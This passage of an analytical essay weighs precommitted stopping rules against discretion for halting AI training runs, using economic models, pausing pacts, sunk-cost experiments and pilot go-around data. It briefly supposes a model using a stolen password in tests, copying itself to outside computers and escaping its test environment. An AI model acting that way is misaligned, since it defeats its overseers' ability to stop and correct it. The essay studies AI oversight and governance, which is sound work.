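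Whoever makes a commitment also chooses how strong to make it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers hold back from strong commitments largely because breaking them has worse consequences. A developer has the same reason to choose a weak commitment, whether it expects surprises or simply expects to break its promise. An outsider who sees a generous escape clause may find it hard to tell which of the two the developer expected.

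### Minimums and caps

Instead of charging for exceptions, a rule can remove some choices and leave the rest free. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask which choices people should take away from their later selves if they expect both temptation and useful new information. In their model, someone divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. The earlier self wants to maximise

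θU(c) + W(k)

and the later self, who actually chooses, maximises

θU(c) + βW(k), with β < 1

U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving, respectively, and θ measures how urgent spending turns out to be. Both selves would agree on θ. They disagree only about the weight on the future, which the later self reduces to β.

Only the later self observes θ. If an outsider could verify it, the person could sign a contract that set the right amount of saving for every value of θ, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. So the person needs flexibility here only because nobody else can check θ. In the invented training run, outsiders could confirm that the model used a stolen password in 3 of 200 trials, so a rule can refer to that fact. The head of training's sense that the test set-up was careless is harder to confirm. Better inspection would let the rule cover more of what is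 now left to discretion.

Suppose a development team has 100 staff-weeks to divide between finishing a model and testing it. Let U and W be logarithms, θ be equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and β be 0.8. The best rule then is to require a minimum of about 44 staff-weeks of testing.

| Urgency of finishing (θ) | Testing the team planned | Testing it chooses with no rule | Testing under the best rule |
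|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 weeks | 62 weeks | 62 weeks |
| 1.0 | 50 weeks | 44 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 1.5 | 40 weeks | 35 weeks | 44 weeks |

The minimum changes nothing when finishing is not urgent. When finishing is very urgent, it forces slightly more testing than the original plan called for, but the minimum is still worthwhile on average. If the team later gave testing only half its proper weight (β = 0.5), the best minimum would rise to 50 weeks and would apply at every level of urgency, leaving no useful flexibility.

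A minimum works because it rules out choices that no information could justify. A later self with urgency θ chooses as the earlier self would with urgency θ/β. At θ = 1.5, the team therefore acts as if the urgency were 1.875, a level that never occurs. Forbidding that choice loses nothing, and the same is true of every choice the team would make at urgencies above 1.2. The best minimum applies from 1.0, because near 1.2 the gain from restraint still exceeds the value of the team's information.

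Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum alone is the best rule only if, roughly, very urgent cases do not become rare too abruptly. With β = 0.8, the probability density may fall by up to about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in θ. If it falls faster, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that also removes some of the middle options. When temptation is mild, almost any distribution meets the condition.

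*Commitment vs. Flexibility* also claimed that, whatever the distribution, the best rule treats all the most urgent cases alike and never makes people in those cases waste resources. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best rule may require some waste in the single most urgent case. Waste can serve as a penalty, so even in this model a simple limit is sometimes worse than a scheme that penalizes extreme choices.

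A minimum stops the team from testing too little but never from testing more. A cap on government spending also restricts in only one direction, and Amador and colleagues apply their result to governments that value spending more than citizens do. Their result holds whether the disagreement is between a person's present and future selves or between two parties. It therefore covers a board whose interests conflict with the public's, a case that the theories of Strotz and of Kydland and Prescott did not cover.

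The model fits an AI halt less well in one respect, because a training run either continues or stops, while testing time can be adjusted week by week. A developer could create intermediate steps, such as suspending outside access to the model before suspending training, and set a minimum response for each warning. The people in charge could then do more than the minimum if they had reason to.

### Dividing the novelty objection

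The break-even example can also show how much a one-way rule helps against unforeseen failures. Halts again cost 5, but there are now five additional emergencies that the trigger does not recognise. A rule that left no discretion would miss all five, and its cost would double from 500 to 1000. If a judge with full discretion catches the same share h of these emergencies as of the others, discretion costs 2540 − 2375h. Discretion now beats the rigid rule when h is above 0.65, down from 0.81.

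Under a one-way rule, the judge can still catch a share h of the five new emergencies, so the cost is 1000 − 475h. This is never more than the cost of the rigid rule, and it is less than the cost of full discretion whenever h is below 0.81, the same threshold as before the new emergencies were added. Those emergencies no longer count against the rule because the judge handles them equally well with or without it.

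That conclusion holds only if the rule doesn't make the judge complacent. When the judge is already fairly good, a modest amount of complacency can cancel the rule's benefit. Suppose h is 0.75. The loss is then 759 under discretion and 644 under the one-way rule. But if people come to assume it's safe to continue whenever the trigger hasn't fired, and so catch only a quarter of the emergencies it misses, the loss under the one-way rule rises to 881, which is worse than under discretion.

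So far we have assumed that every halt averts the whole harm. If a halt averts only a share e, halting on all 100 warnings costs 2500 − 2000e, whereas ignoring them all costs 2000, so the rule is worse when e is below a quarter. A halt could be pointless if the model had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. It could even be harmful if the developer switched off a system that was blocking a cyberattack. The people who wrote the trigger may have foreseen the danger but not that halting would be the wrong response.

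The novelty objection therefore combines the complaint that a fixed trigger will miss new dangers with the complaint that a fixed response may do harm or achieve nothing. A one-way rule answers only the first, because it gives nobody the power to refuse a halt. Granting that power requires an escape clause, which is much riskier because a judge who leans towards continuing can use it to cancel halts. The developer can reduce this risk by charging for its use, or by giving the clause to somebody who did not launch the run and won't profit from the release.

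### Promises between rivals

A halt may also be pointless if a rival continues with an equally dangerous model. Suppose two developers, A and B, each receive 3 if both halt and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Whether A's promise to halt helps depends on its terms.

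| A's promise | B's payoff from halting | B's payoff from continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so A continues | 0 | 1 | Both continue and receive 1 |
| To halt whatever B does | 3 | 4 | B continues; A receives 0 and B receives 4 |
| To halt only if B halts | 3 | 1 | Both halt and receive 3 |

An unconditional promise to halt makes A worse off and doesn't change B's choice. A may still be right to halt if its own model is the main danger, but halting will not end the race. The conditional promise works because B can no longer get ahead by continuing.

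A must be able to see what B is doing soon enough to respond. If A takes a fraction d of the race to discover that B is cheating, B receives 4 until then and 1 afterwards, or 1 + 3d overall. This is more than the 3 B would get by not cheating if d is above two-thirds. A larger payoff for getting ahead would leave A less time to detect cheating.

If both developers make conditional promises, both can halt, each because the other has, or both can continue for the same reason. Escape clauses that release a company when its rival carries on have the same weakness, since two of them can release both companies at once. A joint agreement with a starting date avoids the problem because each developer knows what to expect. No promise will help if B would rather race than have everyone halt, as Karnofsky suspects of some companies. B's payoff from a joint halt is then below 1, and the threat that A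 will continue does not deter B.

### A race in which developers can pledge safety

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* examines conditional pledges in a more detailed race. Two developers compete for a large prize. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move s times as fast. If a developer wins by skipping precautions, there is a probability p that a disaster wipes out all its gains. The paper then simulates a population of 100 developers who tend to copy the strategies that earn most.

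Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If two developers both skip them, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but lose it with probability p. Both would do better being safe if 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above one-third. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so the model predicts that unsafe behaviour will spread unless p is above about 0.78. When p is between one-third and 0.78, developers make choices that leave all of them worse off than if they had all been safe.

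Punishing every unsafe developer would help in that range. Below it, developers gain more from speed than they lose from disasters, and punishing them can remove that gain. A regulator may not know p until the technology is in wide use, so the paper proposes punishing only developers that break a pledge.

In the lower part of the troublesome range, the most successful strategy is a conditional promise with a penalty. Developers pledge, take precautions if their competitor also pledges, skip them if it does not, and slow down a competitor that breaks its pledge. Towards the upper end, developers mostly take precautions without pledging. Some cheating persists if punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat. Safety levels are similar when developers willing to pledge take precautions even if their competitor does not pledge, so the penalty may matter at least as much as the condition.

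The favourable results depend heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. When the paper describes unsafe development as collectively better at low values of p, it counts the developers' gains but not any harm to the public. If a disaster hurt everyone, precautions would be worth taking at lower values of p, and letting developers opt out would be harder to defend. The results support punishing broken pledges, but they don't support making pledges voluntary when the danger is to other people.

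### Coordinated pausing and the law

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a practical version of a joint promise. If a model failed a test, its developer and rival developers would stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and withhold related research. The paper leaves open which models count as similar and how bad a result must be to trigger a pause.

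Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause among AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same outside auditor, or obey a law. Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but nobody enforces it. A contract adds penalties, though a developer might simply pay them and continue. Alaga and Schuett consider a shared auditor especially promising for the near term, because it would test every developer's models the same way and could tell the other developers when a model failed. They think the law should eventually require pausing, with a regulator deciding when work may resume.

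A pact between rival developers to stop work might break competition law in both the United States and the European Union. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence.

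Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could make their commitments without discussing them with each other. That would avoid an explicit agreement, but if each developer promises to halt regardless of what the others do, they end up in the second row of the table above. A public offer to pause if others do would work better in theory, but it looks more like an agreement the law prohibits. Separate contracts with a shared auditor may avoid this problem, since the auditor can report a failed test to the other developers without the developers communicating. Alaga and Schuett also mention that governments have granted exemptions in other industries on matters of public importance. An exemption or a law requiring the pause would be more secure than an untested arrangement.

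Joint pausing makes halts more effective because rivals no longer carry on with the same kind of model. It also increases the losses from false halts. If one trigger stops four developers and each loses 5, the total loss is 20. In the break-even example, that increase eliminated the advantage of always halting. To restore that advantage, the pact would have to avert more harm than one company's halt does, or use a more reliable trigger. Alaga and Schuett accordingly want pauses to be rare and their threshold very high, though they recognise that a high threshold may miss dangerous models.

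Developers also have an incentive to manipulate a shared trigger. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that has fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose open testing and protection for whistleblowers. They also worry that developers could keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then make a sudden leap when it ended. A pact that stops only the largest training runs could therefore delay a danger but make it arrive more suddenly.

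### Commitments that hold too well

Commitment can make a race more dangerous as well as stop it. In a variant of the earlier game, a developer that halts alone receives 2, and both receive −10 if neither halts, because the result is a catastrophe. B will halt if it is sure A won't. A can exploit this by making itself unable to stop, perhaps by signing contracts with ruinous penalties for a late release. B then halts and A receives 4. But B can do the same, and if both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, neither can prevent the catastrophe, so both would have been safer keeping their discretion.

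Very strong penalties for breaking a halt are dangerous too. Suppose a government threatens to destroy the data centre of any developer that secretly trains during an agreed pause. If everyone believes the threat, nobody cheats, but a monitoring error could still trigger an attack. If an attack would do 1000 units of harm and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a false report, an automatic threat has an expected harm of 20 units a year. Suspending the accused developer's work instead, which would do 50 units of harm, would reduce that to 1. Leaving time to check the report before an irreversible penalty would also help, though it would give a real cheat longer to get ahead.

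## Evidence on sunk costs and escalation of commitment

In the break-even example, a rule that halted at every warning did better than any judge who caught fewer than about 81 per cent of the real emergencies. We can't tell from economic theory how many a real judge would catch. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring the influence of money and effort already spent, which might lower that number. Their most famous experiments found a strong effect, but later attempts to repeat them have found anything from a similar effect to none.

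### Staw's investment task

In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer in a company with falling profits. Some decided which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a different officer had already decided. Everyone then saw figures for the next five years. In some versions the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and in the rest the reverse had happened. The students then chose how to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

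In Staw's experiment, students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it $13.1 million on average, while students who had inherited a bad choice gave it only $9.4 million. Bad results increased funding mainly among the students responsible for the original decision. Staw explained this as an attempt to justify what they had done.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran the same task with 400 Americans recruited online. The table compares the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that people gave to the division chosen first, out of a total of $20 million.

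| | Chose it, bad results | Inherited it, bad results | Chose it, good results | Inherited it, good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | 13.1 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 8.4 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 9.0 |

People in the newer experiment again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, and statistically this effect was not much smaller than Staw's. But they gave less after bad results, whereas Staw's students had given more. Responsibility for the choice made no more difference after bad results than after good ones, though the combination of responsibility and bad results had mattered most in 1976. Even people whose chosen division had done badly gave it less than half of the new money.

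The remaining effect of responsibility may have little to do with self-justification. People who choose a division presumably liked it from the start, while people who inherit one may have been given the division they would have rejected. The choosers would then give more later even if they felt no need to defend their choice. This explanation fits the newer figures well, because choosers gave more after good results too, but it fits Staw's less well. Similarly, the head of training may want to continue in week eleven because they proposed the run, or because they always thought such runs were worth the risk. If the second reason is right, replacing them with an equally enthusiastic colleague would make no difference.

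Other attempts to reproduce Staw's result have been less successful. Michał Białek and two colleagues, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of his experiment to 365 people and found that responsibility made no difference. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. The researchers did not ask them to explain their first choice in writing, as Staw's students had, and this may have made them feel less responsible for it. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which people see their own choice fail. Their participants did not escalate. Some cut funding for the failed choice, and others split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both increase escalation, but that escalation can occur without them.

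Białek and colleagues also list mixed results from other teams. One team found escalation in simulated management decisions, another looked for it in marketing and didn't find it, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. Because these results vary so much, a developer can't assume that its head of training will behave like Staw's students.

### Theatre tickets and the radar-blank plane

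Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied how much people had spent, whereas Staw's task varies who made the earlier decision. Their best-known experiment used the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University theatre in 1982. The ticket seller charged each person $15, $13 or $8 at random, and told those who paid less that the theatre was running a promotion. Arkes and Blumer then counted the tickets these people used, excluding six who had come as couples.

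Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those given a $2 discount and 3.29 for those given a $7 discount. All of them could see the same plays at no further cost, so the price they had paid should not have mattered. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect on attendance over the whole season. The early difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount, which is odd if people attend because of how much they spent.

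Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect with a hypothetical question. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90 per cent complete, a rival starts selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10 per cent of the money. A separate group was asked whether to spend the last $1 million of a research budget on starting such a plane after the rival's had appeared, and only 10 of 60 said yes.

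The two questions also differ in more than past spending. In one, $1 million pays for the last tenth of a $10 million plane, and in the other it has to pay for a whole plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed that students might expect a $1 million plane to be poor, so they tried the second question again with a budget of $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes, but those students had to spend ten times as much as the ones finishing a plane. No version offered people who had spent nothing the chance to complete a nearly finished plane for $1 million, which would be like a stranger offering the developer an unfinished model in week eleven. Without that version, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from sunk costs and how much from the low price of finishing.

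Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions has a similar weakness. Students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. In a later version a radio station gave the trip away, so nobody had spent anything, and 44 of 86 students still chose the one worth $100. Arkes and Blumer used this comparison to examine personal involvement. A simpler reading is that many people assume an expensive trip must be better, even when told they expect to enjoy the cheaper one more.

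One of Arkes and Blumer's findings is especially relevant to halts. Students who had already invested in the plane rated its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 for students who had not. Past spending may therefore affect what people believe as well as what they do, though Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or was an excuse for continuing.

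They also asked about the plane in the third person, as a decision for "Acme Airlines". Even with no role in the company, 37 of 58 students wanted to finish the plane, while only 2 of the 37 asked about starting one wanted to do so. Bringing in an outsider may therefore reduce the sunk-cost effect without removing it. Białek and colleagues describe a related finding by Christopher Olivola, whose participants were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Other remedies are uncertain too. A well-known result on reducing escalation failed to replicate in 2021, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications. Teaching didn't help in Arkes and Blumer's research either, as economics students who had covered sunk costs that term chose the expensive ski trip about as often as psychology students who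 had never taken economics.

Experiments with real effort or money give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse lottery, and the general habit of overvaluing what one owns explained only about a third of this. But in research by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, cited by Białek and colleagues, the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories and did the reverse in their actual behaviour. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* records that a researcher tried and failed three times to reproduce an effect of past effort.

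Arkes and Blumer thought people honour sunk costs because they hate to look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later experiments on this idea and reproduced the results of two. People rated avoiding waste as their most important reason in only one of those two. A single motive is therefore unlikely to explain everything researchers call a sunk-cost effect. Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* draws the same lesson from Dustin Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of research on escalation. The causes covered in the meta-analysis include protecting one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and lack of information. A person who lacks information isn't necessarily making a mistake by continuing.

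### When past spending is a good reason to continue

In a 2007 paper quoted in Gwern's essay, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that past spending usually reveals something about the future. The case for ignoring sunk costs assumes that it doesn't. Suppose engineers know that a fault is in one of ten components and that each costs $1 million to inspect. The first inspection has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. After eight failures, the engineers have spent $8 million without finding it, but only two components remain, so the next inspection has a one in two chance.

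Past spending can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a project is equally likely to be feasible or impossible. If it is feasible, it has a one in two chance of succeeding each month. The chance of success in the first month is then one in four. After three failed months, the chance of success in the fourth is one in eighteen, because repeated failure suggests that the project is impossible. McAfee and colleagues find that past spending is irrelevant only if the chance of success at the next step never changes.

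An experiment on mice, which Gwern's essay also describes, separated past investment from future value. Some mothers raised eight pups and others raised four. Shortly before a male intruder arrived, the researchers took four pups from some of the larger litters. If past effort mattered, those mothers should have defended their remaining pups more fiercely than mothers who had only ever had four, but they didn't. Mothers with eight pups still in the nest were the fiercest, as expected if only the pups' future counted.

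McAfee and colleagues give two more reasons to persist. One is that people with little time left have less opportunity to recover the cost of starting something new. The other is option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. A heavy loss suggests that a project's returns vary widely. An owner who can quit whenever things get worse benefits from wide variation, because they can keep the large gains and limit the losses.

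Option value often favours halting a dangerous AI system. A developer can usually save a training run and resume it later, so after a month's pause the developer can still continue or quit. If the developer continues instead and the model escapes its test environment during that month, quitting may no longer limit the loss. The argument for continuing is stronger when a pause would be hard to reverse, for example because key staff would leave or a rival would take the market.

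Reputation can also give the person deciding a sensible reason to persist. A manager who abandons a large project may look unreliable or lose the next promotion, while the company pays for continuing it. Persisting can therefore benefit the manager even when it is wrong for everyone else. Teaching such a manager about sunk costs would achieve little because the manager, like Kydland and Prescott's policymakers, has made no mistake.

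Gwern argues that sunk-cost behaviour has not been shown to do individuals much harm and may help them learn, because people who keep abandoning projects never find out what finishing one is worth. This defence is much weaker for a single, very large training run, because learning from a run that goes badly is possible only if the damage is small enough for the developer to try again.

### How escalation spreads through an organisation

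In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build a nuclear power plant, later known as Shoreham, for an estimated $70 million and planned to open it in 1973. *Vicarious entrapment* recounts how the company kept building despite cost overruns, trouble with regulators and growing evidence that the plant made no economic sense. The company eventually spent more than $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially.

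Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied Shoreham in 1993 and concluded that the reasons for continuing a project change as it ages. Early on, managers continue because the project looks profitable. When it disappoints, those who chose it defend their judgment, first to themselves and then to investors and the public. By the later stages, the organisation has hired people, borrowed money and made political allies on the assumption that the project will go ahead, so even a new chief executive with no past decision to justify would find it very hard to stop.

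By that stage, past commitments have made stopping costly in its own right. Abandoning Shoreham threatened the company's survival, so continuing could have been the better choice even without counting the money already spent. The pressure to stop came largely from outside the company. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not safely evacuate the surrounding area in an accident. The company gave up the plant in 1989, after others had made opening it nearly impossible and a settlement with New York State had made closing it affordable by letting the company raise its prices.

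A developer that has already promised customers a release date faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A psychological remedy, such as handing the decision to someone new, would not reduce what the developer loses by stopping. Shoreham is only one case, though, and it became famous because it went so badly. Companies that continued through similar trouble and ended up with a useful power plant rarely appear in research on escalation.

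Some organisations create sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. Once the steel and concrete were in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Politicians also appeal to sunk costs in public. In 1981 a senator defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by saying that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling" of taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer accept that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but the supporters presumably thought voters would find this argument persuasive.

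The Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the sunk-cost fallacy one of its names, may have survived because of similar politics. According to Gwern's essay, the British government privately considered it a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles made it hard to withdraw. The politicians and officials who kept it going were protecting their own interests and may not have been confused about sunk costs.

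### Language models in Staw's task

Developers increasingly use AI models to test and monitor other models, so a model may well help decide whether a warning justifies a halt. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini in 6,500 trials based on Staw's task. Unlike Staw's students, when the model decided alone after bad results, it gave slightly less of the $20 million to a division it had chosen itself ($4.65 million on average) than to a failing division somebody else had chosen ($5.18 million). In 500 trials with its own failed choice, it never gave that division more than $8 million.

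In another experiment, o4-mini advised a vice-president who proposed where the money should go. When the original division was failing, o4-mini never supported putting more money into it, but supported moving the money to the better division in only 12.6 per cent of trials. When the original division was doing well, it supported moving money away from it in 85.8 per cent of trials. An adviser that rejects most proposals after bad results, including good ones, would not be very useful to someone deciding whether to stop a training run.

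The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. All of these trials involved a failing division that the models had supposedly chosen. Discussions ended in escalation 46.2 per cent of the time when one copy decided and the other only advised, and 99.2 per cent of the time (249 out of 251) when the two were equals.

That last figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper reports that consumer products received an average of 46 per cent of the money in one group and 99 per cent in the other, but 49 per cent overall. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 73 per cent. The two group averages are identical to the escalation rates, so somebody may have copied them into the wrong column. The escalation rates could still be right, but the error makes it hard to know how the models divided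 the money.

In the final experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. The executive had stock options tied to the division, a job at risk, a divorce under way and a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no comparison group without these personal pressures, so it can't identify which detail mattered. The stock options also gave the executive an ordinary financial reason to fund the division, and the model may have been acting out the character it was given.

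A developer that checks only whether a model gives sound advice on its own learns little about how several copies will behave as a panel that has been given the project's history and the company's goals. The developer should test the whole arrangement, using past warnings whose causes it now knows. These should include false alarms, because otherwise a panel that always recommended halting would get a perfect score. The specific results from o4-mini matter less than the need for this testing, since developers have replaced it with much more capable models that may behave differently.

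### From investment decisions to AI halts

Nearly all the experiments concern projects that are losing money, but a training run may be going very well commercially in week eleven when a warning comes that the model could be dangerous. A more capable model may be both more profitable and more dangerous. The head of training then isn't hoping that another $40 million will rescue a bad investment. Staw's theory would still apply if halting felt like admitting that the run had been a mistake, but it need not feel that way when the model is a success.

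The inflated estimates in the radar-blank plane experiment may carry over better to an AI company. If past spending makes people too optimistic about a plane's profits, it could also make them too ready to believe that a careless test set-up explains the 3 trials out of 200. But nobody in these experiments had to interpret an ambiguous warning, and Staw's students saw figures that clearly showed which division was doing better. Ambiguity makes it easier for a biased person to find a comforting explanation, so the effect might be stronger in an AI company than in his experiment.

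Danger to other people might make the person in charge more careful, or it might make the warning more painful to accept. One of the few comparisons comes from medicine. Białek and colleagues cite research in which doctors continued an unsuccessful treatment that they would not have started for another patient with the same symptoms. But a doctor who stops treatment may feel they are abandoning the patient, whereas stopping a training run is meant to protect people.

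The timing also differs, since five years pass between the two decisions in Staw's story and his task includes no alarm or deadline. A person with an hour to decide has less time to invent a justification for continuing, but also less time to consult anyone who would challenge it. These experiments can't show which effect matters more.

Whether the bias justifies a fixed rule depends on its size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the head of training would catch 90 per cent of real emergencies if someone else had launched the run. In Staw's experiment, people whose own choice had failed gave it $3.6 million more than people who had inherited a failure, or 18 per cent of the budget. Dhanda and colleagues found a gap of $1.4 million, or 7 per cent. If responsibility reduced the chance of halting by the same number of percentage points, the head of training would catch 72 per cent of emergencies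 on Staw's figures and 83 per cent on the newer ones. The break-even point was 81 per cent, so the fixed rule would be better on Staw's figures but worse on the newer ones. Dividing a budget is a poor stand-in for deciding whether to halt, but even a rough example shows that a bias can be real and still too small to justify a binding rule.

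## Evidence on stopping rules set in advance

A fixed rule would cancel out any bias in the head of training, provided that the head of training obeyed it. In the break-even example, halting on all 100 warnings produced a loss of 500, and ignoring them all produced a loss of 2000. If people act on only a share x of the warnings, picked at random, the loss is

2000 − 1500x

An ordinary decision-maker who caught 70 per cent of real emergencies lost 710, so the rule does better only if people follow it more than 86 per cent of the time. Researchers have studied how well executives, pilots, bank lenders and the committees that oversee medical trials keep to such rules.

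### Executives with a failing product

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product after its launch had failed. The executives had a strong bias towards keeping it. They tested five ways of reducing this bias. Neither better information nor having executives commit at launch to their own stopping rule helped much. The two most effective methods were committing executives to a rule someone else had already set and giving the decision to stop or continue to a new person. Bringing in a new person worked marginally better, but no method removed the bias completely.

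AI developers write their own frontier safety frameworks, so the failure of self-written rules is the most worrying of these results. The executives may have set themselves lenient rules, or they may have set reasonable ones and then found excuses not to apply them. Having an outsider write the rules would solve only the first problem. Solving the second would require someone else to apply them. The experiments may understate how well self-written rules work, because an executive in an experiment loses nothing by breaking one, whereas a developer that breaks a published pledge at least risks embarrassment.

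An earlier comparison, Simonson and Staw (1992), was more favorable to targets. It found three remedies for escalation especially effective: making failure less threatening, setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decide instead of how things turn out. FORRT lists the last result as having failed to replicate in 2021. That attempt didn't concern minimum targets, so the finding about them still rests on the original study.

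Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested two of Staw's recommendations in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one, a remedy that also has some support from experiments. They found no support for reducing the risk of project failure, which is close to Simonson and Staw's first remedy.

Stopping rules can also make people quit too soon. In experiments published in 1995, Chip Heath found that people often set a budget and abandon the project once they have spent it, even when finishing would bring in more than it costs. They kept spending too long mainly when they had set no budget or could not easily track their spending. A spending limit is easy to write and hard to dispute, but the amount spent has no connection with danger. A $440 million cap on the developer's training run would have stopped it in week eleven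 whether or not the model had used a stolen password, and would not have stopped it any earlier if the model had misbehaved in week two.

### Pilots and unstable landings

Airline crews work under a written rule for halting a landing. By a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, the aircraft has to be on the right path, at the right speed and set up to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and airline policy generally requires a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and tries again. The trigger consists mostly of instrument readings and pilots have trained for the response, so a precommitted halt ought to work here if it can work anywhere.

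Crews hardly ever obey the rule to abandon an unstable approach. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of those. A rule followed this rarely would lose 1955 in the break-even example, hardly better than having no rule. Compliance with the rule as written may be even lower. Most airlines require a go-around if a single measurement is outside its limits, but operators in the study said that their monitoring software reports only approaches with more than one measurement outside the limits.

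To find out why, the study surveyed 2,340 pilots. If a pilot had both flown a go-around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, the researchers randomly chose which of the two events the pilot would describe.

| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable approach they continued |
|---|---|---|
| How risky the instability seemed (1 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Wind shear | 20% | 13% |
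| Poor view of the runway | 19% | 10% |
| Contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |
| Influence of their own experience (1 to 4) | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Influence of pressure from peers or the profession (1 to 4) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Influence of commercial pressure (1 to 4) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Thought afterwards that they had decided wrongly (1 to 6) | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Pilots who continued said that commercial pressure mattered little. They relied on their own experience and their crew's competence, and they thought they could manage the approach. But pilots may be reluctant to admit to commercial pressure, and those who landed safely may remember the approach as less alarming than it was. The survey randomly selected which event each pilot described, not what happened during it, so it can't show that misjudging the risk caused anyone to continue.

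Pilots went around more often when the weather was bad, which suggests that they were using their discretion with some sense. The loss of 1955 is therefore too harsh, because it is based on the assumption that people ignore warnings at random. But many of the pilots who landed thought afterwards that they should not have. Among those who went around, 56 per cent remembered somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who continued. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a go-around seldom happens unless somebody calls for it.

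The managers responsible for the rule mostly did not know how often crews broke it. Of the 128 managers who gave Blajev and Curtis usable answers, 34 were willing to estimate compliance across the industry, and their average estimate was 20 per cent, about seven times the true figure. The 54 who estimated their own airline's rate put it at 34 per cent on average. The respondents were probably more interested in the subject than other managers, since fewer than one in five of those who opened the survey finished it. Nine in ten worked for airlines that collected flight data, so the evidence was usually available to check. Pilots had little reason to fear that anyone would check it, and only about half thought their company reprimanded crews for continuing an unstable approach.

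Some of the disobedience is a reasonable response to a crude trigger. Blajev and Curtis conclude that the Foundation's own guidelines may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. Go-arounds are dangerous too, and crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The trigger also misses real emergencies. In a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway, just over half of those that happened on landing followed a fully stable approach. The aircraft became unstable only during the landing, after passing the usual check. A developer that tests its model only at fixed points in training could miss a danger in the same way.

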